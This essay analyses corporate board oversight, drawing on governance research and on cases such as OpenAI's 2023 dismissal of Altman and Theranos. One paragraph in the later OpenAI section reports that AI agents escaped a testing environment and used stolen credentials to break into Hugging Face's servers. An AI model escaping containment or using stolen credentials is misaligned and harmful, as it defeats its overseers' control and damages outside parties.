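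An example with invented figures shows how this can leave a more independent board less informed. Suppose the chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 if overruled. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of being overruled by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 8, so the chief executive shares the information. With a tougher board, it raises the chance by 30 points, an expected loss of 12, so the chief executive stays silent. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with directors who are friendly to management.

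A large survey of directors is consistent with this. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors reported taking less part in boardroom discussion than those whose chief executive often asked for advice. But these are directors' impressions, and they do not establish that strict monitoring caused directors to participate less.

A friendly board gets more information only if the chief executive wants its advice. An executive who thinks the board has little to offer, or who can get better advice elsewhere, has no reason to tell even a friendly board much.

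### What OpenAI's directors did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

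Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, gave a similar account. She said that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is a less independent witness than Toner, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. "The whole board" is also imprecise, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors who worked at the company preparing the release. The people left out were the outside directors, whose job was to supervise the others.

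Altman disputes that he kept the release from the board. In an interview at a United Nations technology summit in May 2024, he said that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that the company had talked a lot with the board about its release plans. Few people at OpenAI expected the product to be so popular, which reasonably explains why nobody sent the directors a launch date. It does not address Toner's wider complaint that she had come to expect such omissions.

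The release of ChatGPT does not fit the theory of friendly boards well. The outside directors learned about it from social media while the board was still relatively friendly. The departures that Sutskever had been waiting for, which left a majority of the board "not obviously friendly with Sam", did not happen until 2023. Either Altman did not consider the launch important enough to disclose, or he did not expect useful advice about it.

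#### Safety approvals

The evidence about safety approvals is more serious because it concerns false statements as well as omissions. Mira Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go before the deployment safety board, an internal committee that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

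In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described two other episodes, based on interviews with insiders. In late 2022 Altman told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting. The outside directors heard about it when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after the meeting.

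Hagey's sources had their own interests in the story. When lawyers questioned Sutskever about her article, he confirmed a sentence about his reasons for waiting but corrected another that claimed he had expected the staff to cheer Altman's removal. The article seems reliable about the main events but less so about what people thought.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept a release that bypassed safety review on false pretences, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. His point about the board's duty does not depend on that assumption. If directors learn that reviews were skipped only after something goes wrong, they cannot use those reviews to prevent harm.

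#### The startup fund and other interests

OpenAI set up the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in young AI companies, and Altman was its legal owner. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as a director without a financial interest in OpenAI. According to Hagey, the outside directors began asking about the fund in 2023, after one of them overheard a conversation about it at a dinner party.

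OpenAI replied that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had earned nothing from it. The company transferred control to another manager in 2024. If this account is right, Altman did not profit from the fund, but the directors still could not judge a possible conflict of interest they did not know about.

According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers also brought up at the trial OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman had a stake: the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. The evidence about Helion is different because Zilis knew that Altman and Brockman had invested in it. She objected to a proposed deal because Helion did not yet have a product, so her complaint was mainly about their judgment.

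#### What directors heard about one another

An executive can also influence what directors believe about one another. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI. Sutskever, who remembered it as praising Anthropic, thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley complained that Altman had misrepresented to another director her position on removing Toner.

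Altman partly conceded this point. When he rejoined the board in March 2024, he said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI but should have handled the situation with more grace and care, and he apologised. He did not admit to misleading anyone. Directors who rarely met without him would have found it hard to check a remark of this kind unless they compared notes. The outside directors did compare notes, and this was one of the steps that led to his dismissal.

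### Sutskever's memorandum

By autumn 2023 the three outside directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman, but they needed evidence from inside the company. After Sutskever confided in them, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the resulting 52-page memorandum only to those three, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He wrote a similar memorandum about Brockman.

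Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he had "fully believed" what she told him. Much of the evidence in the chief scientist's dossier therefore came from the chief technology officer. The directors also heard some of Murati's complaints from her directly, but she could not independently confirm a document that she had largely supplied.

Some of the memorandum's claims had passed through several people. It alleged that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, has since denied that it fired Altman, saying that it asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI and that he chose OpenAI.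 Murati also told Sutskever how Brockman had allegedly left an earlier employer, and Sutskever did not check this with Brockman.

The section on safety approvals had the same weakness. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of Jason Kwon, who handled legal matters at OpenAI, on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever relied on Murati's screenshots and did not speak to Kwon. He later admitted that he did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it, though he had thought he knew at the time.

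The memorandum named people the directors might want to interview, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, both researchers at OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. When asked why he had not spoken to other people named in it, he said it had not occurred to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had learned no facts that changed his view of Altman.

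Despite these gaps, the memorandum included some incidents that Sutskever knew about firsthand. He said, for example, that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati repeated her central complaints under oath in 2025. The directors also had evidence from other sources, such as the safety approvals that Toner had checked. The evidence justified an investigation, but much of it was too indirect to decide its outcome.

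Sutskever kept the discussions secret because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear" if he knew about them. Nearly everyone who could confirm or correct the memorandum reported to Altman, so each interview would have increased the risk that he found out. The models leave out this risk. In Aghion and Tirole's version, a board learns either everything or nothing, and it can investigate without alerting the executive. OpenAI's directors had partial information, and seeking more risked alerting Altman.

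### Why the board explained so little

Because of the same secrecy, the directors could say little in public. Murati and other executives pressed them for a fuller justification of the dismissal, and she later testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted", Robertson and colleagues reported. According to Hagey, the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati herself had given them some of their most detailed evidence, so they could not explain their reasons to her in front of her colleagues.

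The directors probably also had legal reasons for saying little. A public accusation of lying risks a lawsuit, especially when the accuser has not interviewed the main witnesses. The directors therefore made only a general statement about Altman's lack of candour, which employees could not check or compare with their own experience of him.

Better preparation could have eased this problem without alerting Altman. The directors could have asked Murati beforehand whether she would stand by her complaints in public, and dropped or delayed the plan if she refused. They could also have built the public case on matters they knew about firsthand. For instance, they could have cited the missing safety approvals without relying on a confidential witness, though doing so would have embarrassed the company and Microsoft.

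### Theranos

Unlike OpenAI's outside directors, who knew which questions to ask, the directors of Theranos lacked both the expertise and an independent source of information. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company, in 2003 and claimed that its devices could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Her directors included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former secretary of defense William Perry, and retired Marine general James Mattis. A few members had medical training, including Bill Frist, a surgeon and former senator, but none specialized in laboratory testing.

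Mattis testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that for most of his time on the board he had not known that Theranos was running patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. He had seen the company's own device and believed that it worked. His military experience did not help him evaluate a blood analyser, and Holmes was the person who explained the results to him.

An earlier board had come closer to acting. In 2008 two executives told a director that the company's revenue forecasts were unrealistic, according to *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the reporter who later exposed the company. The directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked to them for about two hours and changed their minds. Soon afterwards she dismissed the two executives, and the board lost its source of information. By the end of 2013 she also held more than 99% of the votes, so later directors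 had little formal authority over her either.

The truth came out through people Holmes could not control. Tyler Shultz, an employee and George Shultz's grandson, warned his grandfather, who believed Holmes instead. Tyler and another employee, Erika Cheung, took their concerns to regulators and to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in The Wall Street Journal in October 2015. Federal inspectors found serious failings at the company's California laboratory, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own devices. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

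At both Theranos and OpenAI, directors normally got technical information through the chief executive, and employees who knew about a problem had to bypass the chief executive to report it. Theranos was a fraud, though, and no court has made any such finding about OpenAI.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute over such contacts broke out at OpenAI in autumn 2026. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August.

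On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

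OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company did not describe the information or policies in more detail.

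The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Chan also reports that the researchers fear the company's statements about the case have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

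The public evidence does not settle who is right. A laboratory has good reasons to restrict what its staff disclose, since details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers and competitors. An employee could also break those restrictions while honestly trying to inform an evaluator. OpenAI could resolve part of the dispute by showing the relevant messages to someone both sides trust.

The dismissals may affect what the overseers learn even if OpenAI's account is correct. Other employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong, so they cannot tell what they are allowed to disclose. Cautious employees may tell METR less, and perhaps the safety committees as well. An executive who wanted to keep a board uninformed could get the same result with a vague but legitimate confidentiality rule, so the board needs to understand how the company enforces such a rule.

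### What a board can learn for itself

Delaware law lets any director inspect a company's books and records without the chief executive's approval, for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. Toner's request for the safety approvals shows how much a director can learn from a single document. But a director has to know that a record should exist before asking for it, and nobody had told the outside directors about the test in India.

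A board can also require evidence before it approves a proposal. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the other side can verify without effort, from "soft" information, which is only a recommendation. In a variant of their model where one project would cause a loss, an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until the executive provides hard information ruling that project out. A signed decision from a safety committee is close to hard information, while a chief executive's assurance that the lawyers have cleared a model is soft until a director asks the lawyers.

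Employees can fill some of the gaps, as the one in the corridor did, but they are less reliable as a regular source because executives control their pay and promotion. Murati's example suggests that even a very senior employee may speak in private but refuse to in public. Protected reporting channels would reduce the risk to employees, but directors would still have to check what they heard.

Outside investigators can test a claim directly if they have access. The inspectors who visited Theranos had legal powers, so they did not need Holmes's permission. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited it to, and OpenAI set the rules for what its employees could tell METR.

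## What personal ties do to directors' decisions

A director who has good information about a chief executive must still be willing to act on it. American stock exchanges try to ensure this by requiring most directors of a listed company to be independent, which broadly means that they don't work for the company and have no financial or family ties to its chief executive. A director can pass this test and still be the chief executive's old classmate, or owe the seat to the chief executive's recommendation. A director is socially independent if he or she has no friendship, shared schooling or similar personal tie with the chief executive. Economists have looked for effects of such ties mainly in pay, mergers and how readily boards dismiss chief executives whose companies do badly.

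### Friends, classmates and appointees

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, collected the backgrounds of directors and chief executives at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They treated a shared university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry as a sign of an informal tie. By the usual legal definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% had a majority of directors who were also socially independent. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were legally independent, but only five were also socially independent. One director who was not socially independent came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

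Having a legally independent board made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. When the board was also socially independent, total pay was $3.3 million lower on average, against a sample average of $12.8 million. Among legally independent boards, those with social ties were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results.

These findings are associations, and companies may choose friendly directors for good reasons. A complicated business, for example, might need both a highly paid chief executive and a board that gets on with them. Hwang and Kim answer that the extra pay on socially tied boards was followed by worse operating results, which complexity does not easily explain. Their measure is also rough, because two people from the same region and industry may never have met, or may dislike each other.

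Personal ties can be measured more clearly in France, where much of the business elite comes from a few highly selective colleges, the *grandes écoles*, whose graduates often know one another. In *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, Nguyen (2012) used a directory of French executives to trace shared schools and careers, with 2,536 half-yearly observations of the largest listed companies between 1994 and 2001. A connected chief executive was "almost three times less likely to be fired" for the same poor performance, according to Nguyen in Cambridge Judge Business School's *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2012).

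A board that knows its chief executive well may have good reasons to be patient, so Nguyen controlled for the executive's ability and for the better information that connected boards might have. The result held, but it is still an association, because French executives were not randomly assigned to schools or boards.

Nguyen also followed the chief executives who lost their jobs. Only 62% found new work, but the well connected were more likely to find a job, and a better one. Social ties therefore made dismissal both less likely and less damaging for chief executives. An executive who can expect a good offer elsewhere has less reason to accept a board's terms.

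A chief executive can also gain allies by helping to choose new directors. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director "co-opted" if he or she joined the board after the chief executive took office. Their measure is simple:

Co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ total number of directors

If six of a board's ten members joined after the chief executive took office, its co-option is 0.6. In a sample of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, average co-option was 0.47, although 69% of directors were legally independent.

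Coles and colleagues then estimated how strongly dismissals responded to a company's share returns relative to the market. On a board with average co-option, the elasticity was −1.33, meaning that a 1% rise in the return measure went with a 1.33% fall in the probability of dismissal. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, at about 0.79, the elasticity was −0.48, almost two-thirds smaller. On a fully co-opted board it was close to zero. The proportion of legally independent directors had little effect, but independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive arrived did make dismissals more responsive to poor returns.

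The result concerns how boards respond to poor returns, and does not mean that co-opted boards dismiss fewer people overall. The data on dismissals are also imprecise, because companies often describe a forced exit as voluntary. Coles and colleagues therefore counted every departure before age 60 as forced, which would include someone who left for a better job.

Co-option might also be a consequence of success, because a chief executive who does well stays longer and sees more directors arrive. The study controlled for time in office and also used a change in the rules. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring a majority of independent directors. Companies without one had to recruit directors, who joined after the chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason that had little to do with the company's performance. The estimated effect on dismissals was in the same direction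 but significant only at the 10% level, so it gives a causal reading some support but doesn't settle the question.

### Director deaths and random classmates

Researchers need ties that form or end for unrelated reasons to separate the effect of a tie from a company's reasons for choosing a friendly director. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) used directors who died or reached their company's mandatory retirement age. They studied 2,083 S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007 and counted four kinds of tie between a director and the chief executive: serving together at another organisation, having worked at the same company, having attended the same school at the same time, and being active in the same club or charity.

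The departing independent director had a tie to the chief executive in 151 cases and none in 816. Fracassi and Tate compared the change in company value between the two groups, which removes the effect of losing any director. Companies' market value relative to their book assets rose by about 7% more when the departing director had a tie. A comparison with similar companies that had lost no director gave nearly the same figure.

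This is the best evidence that ties between directors and chief executives do harm, but it is not overwhelming. The main difference was significant only at the 10% level. Just 17 of the 151 departures were deaths, which matters because investors can foresee a retirement. Tied directors may also differ from others in other ways. The gain appeared mainly at companies whose shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that outside pressure can partly replace a strict board. However, the gap between companies with strong and weak rights was not statistically significant.

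Fracassi and Tate also found that companies with many ties made worse acquisitions. Their merger bids cost shareholders an average of $473 million, $354 million more than other companies' bids. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint new directors whom the executive already knew. The stricter independence rules of the early 2000s did not noticeably reduce the share of such directors.

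*Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (Shue, 2013) has the cleanest design. It uses the random assignment of Harvard Business School students to sections to test whether classmates influence one another as executives decades later. Since 1949, the school has divided each entering class into sections of about 90 students who take all their first-year courses together. Administrators balance the sections by background and otherwise assign students at random. In the 2012 working paper, which describes the data more fully, Shue traced 1,051 graduates who became top executives at S&P 1500 companies.

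Executives' pay and their companies' acquisitions varied about 10% less among classmates from the same section than among classmates from different sections. The similarity more than doubled in the year after a class reunion. An influential professor's effect on a whole section's ideas about management would not explain why the similarity rose and fell with reunions. Executives' pay also rose after section-mates in unrelated industries received raises that were due more to a good year in those industries than to the section-mates' own work.

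Shue summarises peer influence with a number, γ. It compares an executive's response to a change in the peer group's average circumstances with the response to an equal change in the executive's own. Under random assignment, Shue's model gives:

Variation between sections ÷ variation within sections = (1 + γ)²

The variation between sections is scaled for their size, so the ratio is 1 if peers have no influence. If executives respond to their peers 10% as strongly as to their own circumstances (γ = 0.1), the ratio is 1.21. At 20% (γ = 0.2), it is 1.44. The ratios in the data were 1.2 to 1.4, so the response to peers was about 10 to 20% as strong.

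Shue's study shows that old friendships can change expensive decisions. It cannot show that a director will protect a chief executive who was once a classmate, because the executives in it mostly worked at different companies. Such friendships can also spread opinions about what a board is for. At the class of 1949's fortieth reunion, a panel led by James Burke of Johnson & Johnson and Peter McColough of Xerox discussed hostile takeovers. Most panelists agreed that managers should weigh the needs of employees and others against their duty to shareholders.

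### When ties improve a board's work

Adams and Ferreira's theory implies that friendly boards do better when a chief executive needs advice and worse when the chief executive needs supervision. Breno Schmidt tested both predictions on 7,154 mergers between 1994 and 2006 in the dissertation *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions* (2009). Schmidt measured success by how much the buyer's share price moved, relative to the market, when the buyer announced the deal. Schmidt also scored companies on their need for supervision, using signs such as spare cash and a well-protected chief executive, and on their need for advice, using signs such as a complex business or an inexperienced chief executive.

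A social tie between the chief executive and the board lowered the announcement return by 1.38 percentage points where the need for supervision was high, and raised it by 1.91 points where the need for advice was high. Ties were also unusually common in the extreme cases, occurring in 64% of the deals that lost shareholders more than $1 billion and close to 58% of those that gained them more than $1 billion. The article that Schmidt (2015) later published under nearly the same title also concluded that the costs and benefits of friendly boards depend on the company's needs.

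Schmidt's figures measure what investors expected on the day, and because companies were free to choose their directors, the figures also show only an association. Bhuyan, García-Feijóo and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of CEO-Board Interpersonal Networks on Cross-Border Merger Outcomes*, support the favourable half of Schmidt's result for international deals. They found that buyers with friendly boards performed better after the merger, and that friendly boards helped most at companies that needed a lot of advice. Studies disagree about how ties affect the number of acquisitions boards approve. Fracassi and Tate found that boards with more ties approved more, whereas Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found that they approved fewer.

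Dismissing a chief executive for misleading the board is clearly part of the board's supervisory role, where the evidence against friendly boards is strongest. But a laboratory's board also has to advise on a technology that few outsiders understand, and to do that it needs information from the executives. The research therefore does not clearly support appointing only directors who have no personal ties to the executives.

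Directors' ties to other companies can improve their supervision, because someone who sits on several boards can compare chief executives. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (2026) finds that boards were significantly more likely to force out a chief executive when the company was doing badly relative to the directors' other companies. Directors were also 0.60 percentage points less likely to miss a significant number of meetings at the worst performer among their companies, a 55% drop from the average rate.

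Directors also have reputations to protect on the other boards where they sit. Schmid, von Meyerinck and Romer (2024), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, found that directors involved in a forced CEO departure later lost votes when they stood for re-election at other companies. The sample covers S&P 1500 companies from 2003 to 2017, according to a summary of the same title in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025). Shareholders punished directors only when the dismissal reflected the board's own failures, such as a poor process. A director who sits on other boards therefore has a reason to prepare a dismissal carefully, and perhaps to avoid one.

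Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation forced companies to make their boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to the other top executives, through new appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors increased, so the two kinds of connection seem to be substitutes. The closer ties were not always harmful, and went with better operating performance at companies that outsiders found hard to understand. But a board that removes the chief executive's friends from among its directors may find more of them among the executives who prepare its papers and on whom it would rely after dismissing the chief executive.

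### How a network acts quickly

A director's tie to the chief executive may sway one vote in the executive's favour, but reversing a dismissal within days takes many people and depends on how those people are connected to one another. *The Boardroom Battleground* (Petrou, Procopiou and colleagues, 2025) treats a dismissal as a contest in which the board and the chief executive each draw power from their position in elite networks. In ordinary business, chief executives at the centre of the executive network launched more deals than others, according to the University of Arkansas' *Highly Connected CEOs More Likely to Broker Mergers and Acquisitions*. The buyer's losses were 3.4 percentage points greater when its chief executive was at the 75th percentile of centrality rather than the 25th.

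The classic study of network position is "Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400–1434" (1993), in which John Padgett and Christopher Ansell reconstructed the marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships of the leading families of Florence. The families who opposed the Medici had intermarried and traded with one another for generations. The Medici instead married into established patrician families from other neighbourhoods and did business with "new men", whose families had risen recently. These two groups had little to do with each other, so they could act together only through the Medici.

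In September 1433, a faction led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi had Cosimo de' Medici arrested and exiled from Florence. A year later, a government friendly to the Medici took office, and Albizzi called his allies to arms against it. His side had several leaders of similar rank, who hesitated and watched one another. Palla Strozzi, one of the richest men in the city, would not commit his forces. The Medici's supporters gathered quickly, even though Cosimo was still in exile, and the city soon recalled him.

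Sociologists call the Medici's position brokerage. A small invented example shows how it works. A board has dismissed its chief executive, Maria. Three investors know one another and three senior engineers know one another, but no investor knows any of the engineers. Maria knows all six. The engineers would resign if they had jobs to go to, and the investors would fund a new company if the engineers joined it. There are nine possible pairs of an investor and an engineer, and none of the nine is in contact, so each group waits for the other. Maria can end the wait in three rounds of calls:

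1. She phones the three engineers, who say they will leave if someone guarantees their salaries.
2. She phones the three investors, tells them this and gets their promise to pay if all three engineers come.
3. She phones the engineers again to say that the money is available, and they tell the board they will resign unless it reinstates her.

The nine calls take an hour and a half, at ten minutes each. Maria has only given the engineers and the investors the assurance each group lacked. Nobody has changed their mind, since the engineers were always willing to leave and the investors to pay.

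If Maria were absent and the other six all knew one another, information would spread just as easily, but they would still have to agree on whose plan to follow. Two investors of equal standing might both want to lead. Albizzi's allies had a similar problem. Brokerage also gives Maria control over what each group hears. She could exaggerate the engineers' determination to the investors, who would have no quick way to check. The board's best chance is to reach the engineers first, explain its reasons and guarantee their jobs.

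In Padgett and Ansell's account, the ties in Cosimo's network grew up for reasons other than political use, and the family discovered only later what it could do with them. They also stressed that Cosimo rarely made his aims plain, which let very different supporters each believe that he was serving them. Quick, coordinated action is therefore weak evidence of a plot, because members of a network built through marriages or investments can use it for a new purpose as soon as a crisis gives them a reason to.

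OpenAI's crisis only partly fits this pattern. Altman was in touch with Microsoft, senior staff and the directors over the same weekend and could carry offers between them, as a broker would. But Mira Murati was also dealing directly with Microsoft's executives, so the coalition did not depend on him alone. The text messages document these contacts, but the claim that the contacts sped up the staff revolt is an inference. Employees who worked together every day could organise without a broker, and they had their own shares to protect.

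### Useem's inner circle and its decline

In the late twentieth century, some sociologists thought that a single network connected most of America's large companies. Michael Useem's *The Inner Circle* (1984) describes this network in a study of business leaders in the United States and Britain. The inner circle was the minority of senior executives and directors who served on the boards of several large companies. Useem found that they valued outside board seats largely as a way to learn what was happening elsewhere in business, which he called "business scan". A bank's chief executive who also sat on the boards of a steelmaker and a retailer would know how all three were coping with inflation or a new law.

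This breadth made members of the inner circle more likely to think about the interests of large companies in general. They were also more active than other executives in business associations, government advisory bodies and the governing boards of universities and charities. Useem's mechanism works slowly, by building a shared outlook and a habit of consultation.

Mark Mizruchi argued in *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013) that this unity had disappeared. In his account, an active government and strong unions kept the leaders of big business moderate and pragmatic after the Second World War, while the large banks, whose boards brought chief executives together, helped them settle their differences. By the 1980s unions and regulation were weaker, and business leaders had less need to stand together. The banks then lost their central position, and a wave of takeovers removed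 many of the chief executives who had led the old elite. Companies remained good at winning favours for themselves but became worse at acting on shared problems.

Research on board membership partly supports this argument. Johan Chu and Gerald Davis reported in "Who Killed the Inner Circle?" (2016) that the network of shared directors among large American companies thinned after 2000, as boards stopped favouring candidates who already held many seats. But technology executives and investors also meet through start-ups they have funded, companies they have sold to one another and former employers. A count of board seats at large listed companies would miss most of these ties.

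Mizruchi's argument is about whether business leaders can agree on questions such as taxes or health care, which takes years of compromise. An elite too divided to do that may still be able to restore one chief executive, which requires a few dozen people to agree on one thing for a few days. Division among business leaders may even make directors' position harder. Directors in Useem's inner circle could have turned to respected peers at other companies for public support, while OpenAI's outside directors had few prominent business leaders willing to defend them.

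### How AI laboratories found their overseers

Directors have personal networks too, and several of OpenAI's came to the board through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a serious danger. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large funder close to the movement, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI.

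Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, was also a trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner served on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of the effective altruism community.

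These ties are on the public record, but the claim that they caused Altman's dismissal is a weak inference. Two of the four votes came from Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who were not prominent in the movement, and the directors' sworn explanations centred on Altman's honesty. The ties probably had more influence on who became a director and whom the board could call in an emergency. Shared acquaintances would have made the conversation with the Amodeis about a merger easier to arrange. A network of researchers and charities could offer the board ideas and a possible new chief executive, but not the money and computing power that Microsoft could offer the staff.

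D'Angelo, by contrast, had ties that might have led him to support Altman. He had been Facebook's chief technology officer, and Y Combinator backed Quora in 2014, the year Altman became Y Combinator's president. D'Angelo still voted to dismiss him. The statistical studies describe average tendencies across hundreds of companies, so they cannot predict how one director will vote.

Shivon Zilis sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 while working for Elon Musk, an outsider with a stake in OpenAI's affairs, and she had twins with him in 2021. The legal definition of independence would not easily cover this relationship, because it concerns ties to the company and its chief executive. The relationship is documented, but it does not by itself establish that she voted or passed on information as Musk wished.

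Zilis was one of three directors who left in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. The others were Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who was also on Microsoft's board, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who ran for president. The four votes that dismissed Altman in November would have been one short of a majority on the nine-member board. No one knows how the three would have voted, but given Hoffman's ties to Altman and Microsoft, it is hard to imagine him agreeing without consulting either of them.

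Coles and colleagues' measure fits the case fairly well. D'Angelo and McCauley joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019, so two of the three outside directors who voted against him were not co-opted. But Altman had helped to found OpenAI and was on its board from the start, so he may have had a say in the earlier appointments too. The measure also counts every later recruit as an ally of the chief executive, including any whom other directors chose for their independence.

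At Anthropic, overseers had ties to the founders. Luke Muehlhauser, an early director, worked at Open Philanthropy under Karnofsky, who by then had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety, led the company's first large investment round. The trust that appoints some of its directors began with five members, among them Zach Robinson, who ran an effective altruism charity, and Paul Christiano, who had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. In the early 2020s few people outside this community had thought seriously about the dangers of advanced AI, so the company had few candidates if it wanted overseers who cared about those dangers. Some of the people best qualified to restrain Anthropic's founders were therefore their former colleagues and friends.

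## How threats to leave change a board's decision

A director who owes the chief executive nothing may still vote to reinstate them because losing staff, investors or suppliers looks worse. When these groups threaten to leave, the directors have to judge, often within days, how likely they are to go and how much damage their departure would do.

### The cost of holding and the cost of yielding

A board that holds to its decision faces one of two outcomes. If the people making the threat carry it out, the board loses a large amount, D. If they stay after all, it loses a smaller amount, S, through weeks of disruption and ill feeling. Let q be the probability that they really leave. The cost of holding is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities:

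Cost of holding = qD + (1 − q)S

Yielding costs Y. This includes the harm the directors expect from an executive they do not trust, and the credibility they lose, since people who have seen a board back down will expect it to do so again. A board that simply compares expected losses gives way when:

qD + (1 − q)S > Y

Solving for q gives the probability above which the board should yield:

q* = (Y − S) ÷ (D − S)

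Suppose a company is worth $80 billion (all figures here are invented). A mass resignation would destroy $60 billion of that value, an empty threat would cost $4 billion, and reinstating the chief executive would cost $11 billion. The directors should give way once they think the chance that the staff will leave is above q* = (11 − 4) ÷ (60 − 4) = 0.125, or one in eight. They may therefore be right to yield even when the threat is probably a bluff.

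People who want the board to yield can try to raise q or D. They can also lower Y, the cost of yielding, by offering concessions, as Altman did when he accepted an inquiry and gave up his board seat. In the example, cutting Y from $11 billion to $7.5 billion halves the threshold to about 6%.

Y, the harm from yielding, is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Directors can count this week's resignations, but they cannot know whether an executive will ignore them three years later because they backed down. They are therefore likely to underestimate Y. The value of q changes from day to day, partly in response to what the directors say and do.

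### When the board's purpose is not the company

A board that answers to shareholders can measure D in dollars. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. For them, D was the damage to that mission, which could be much smaller than the damage to the company.

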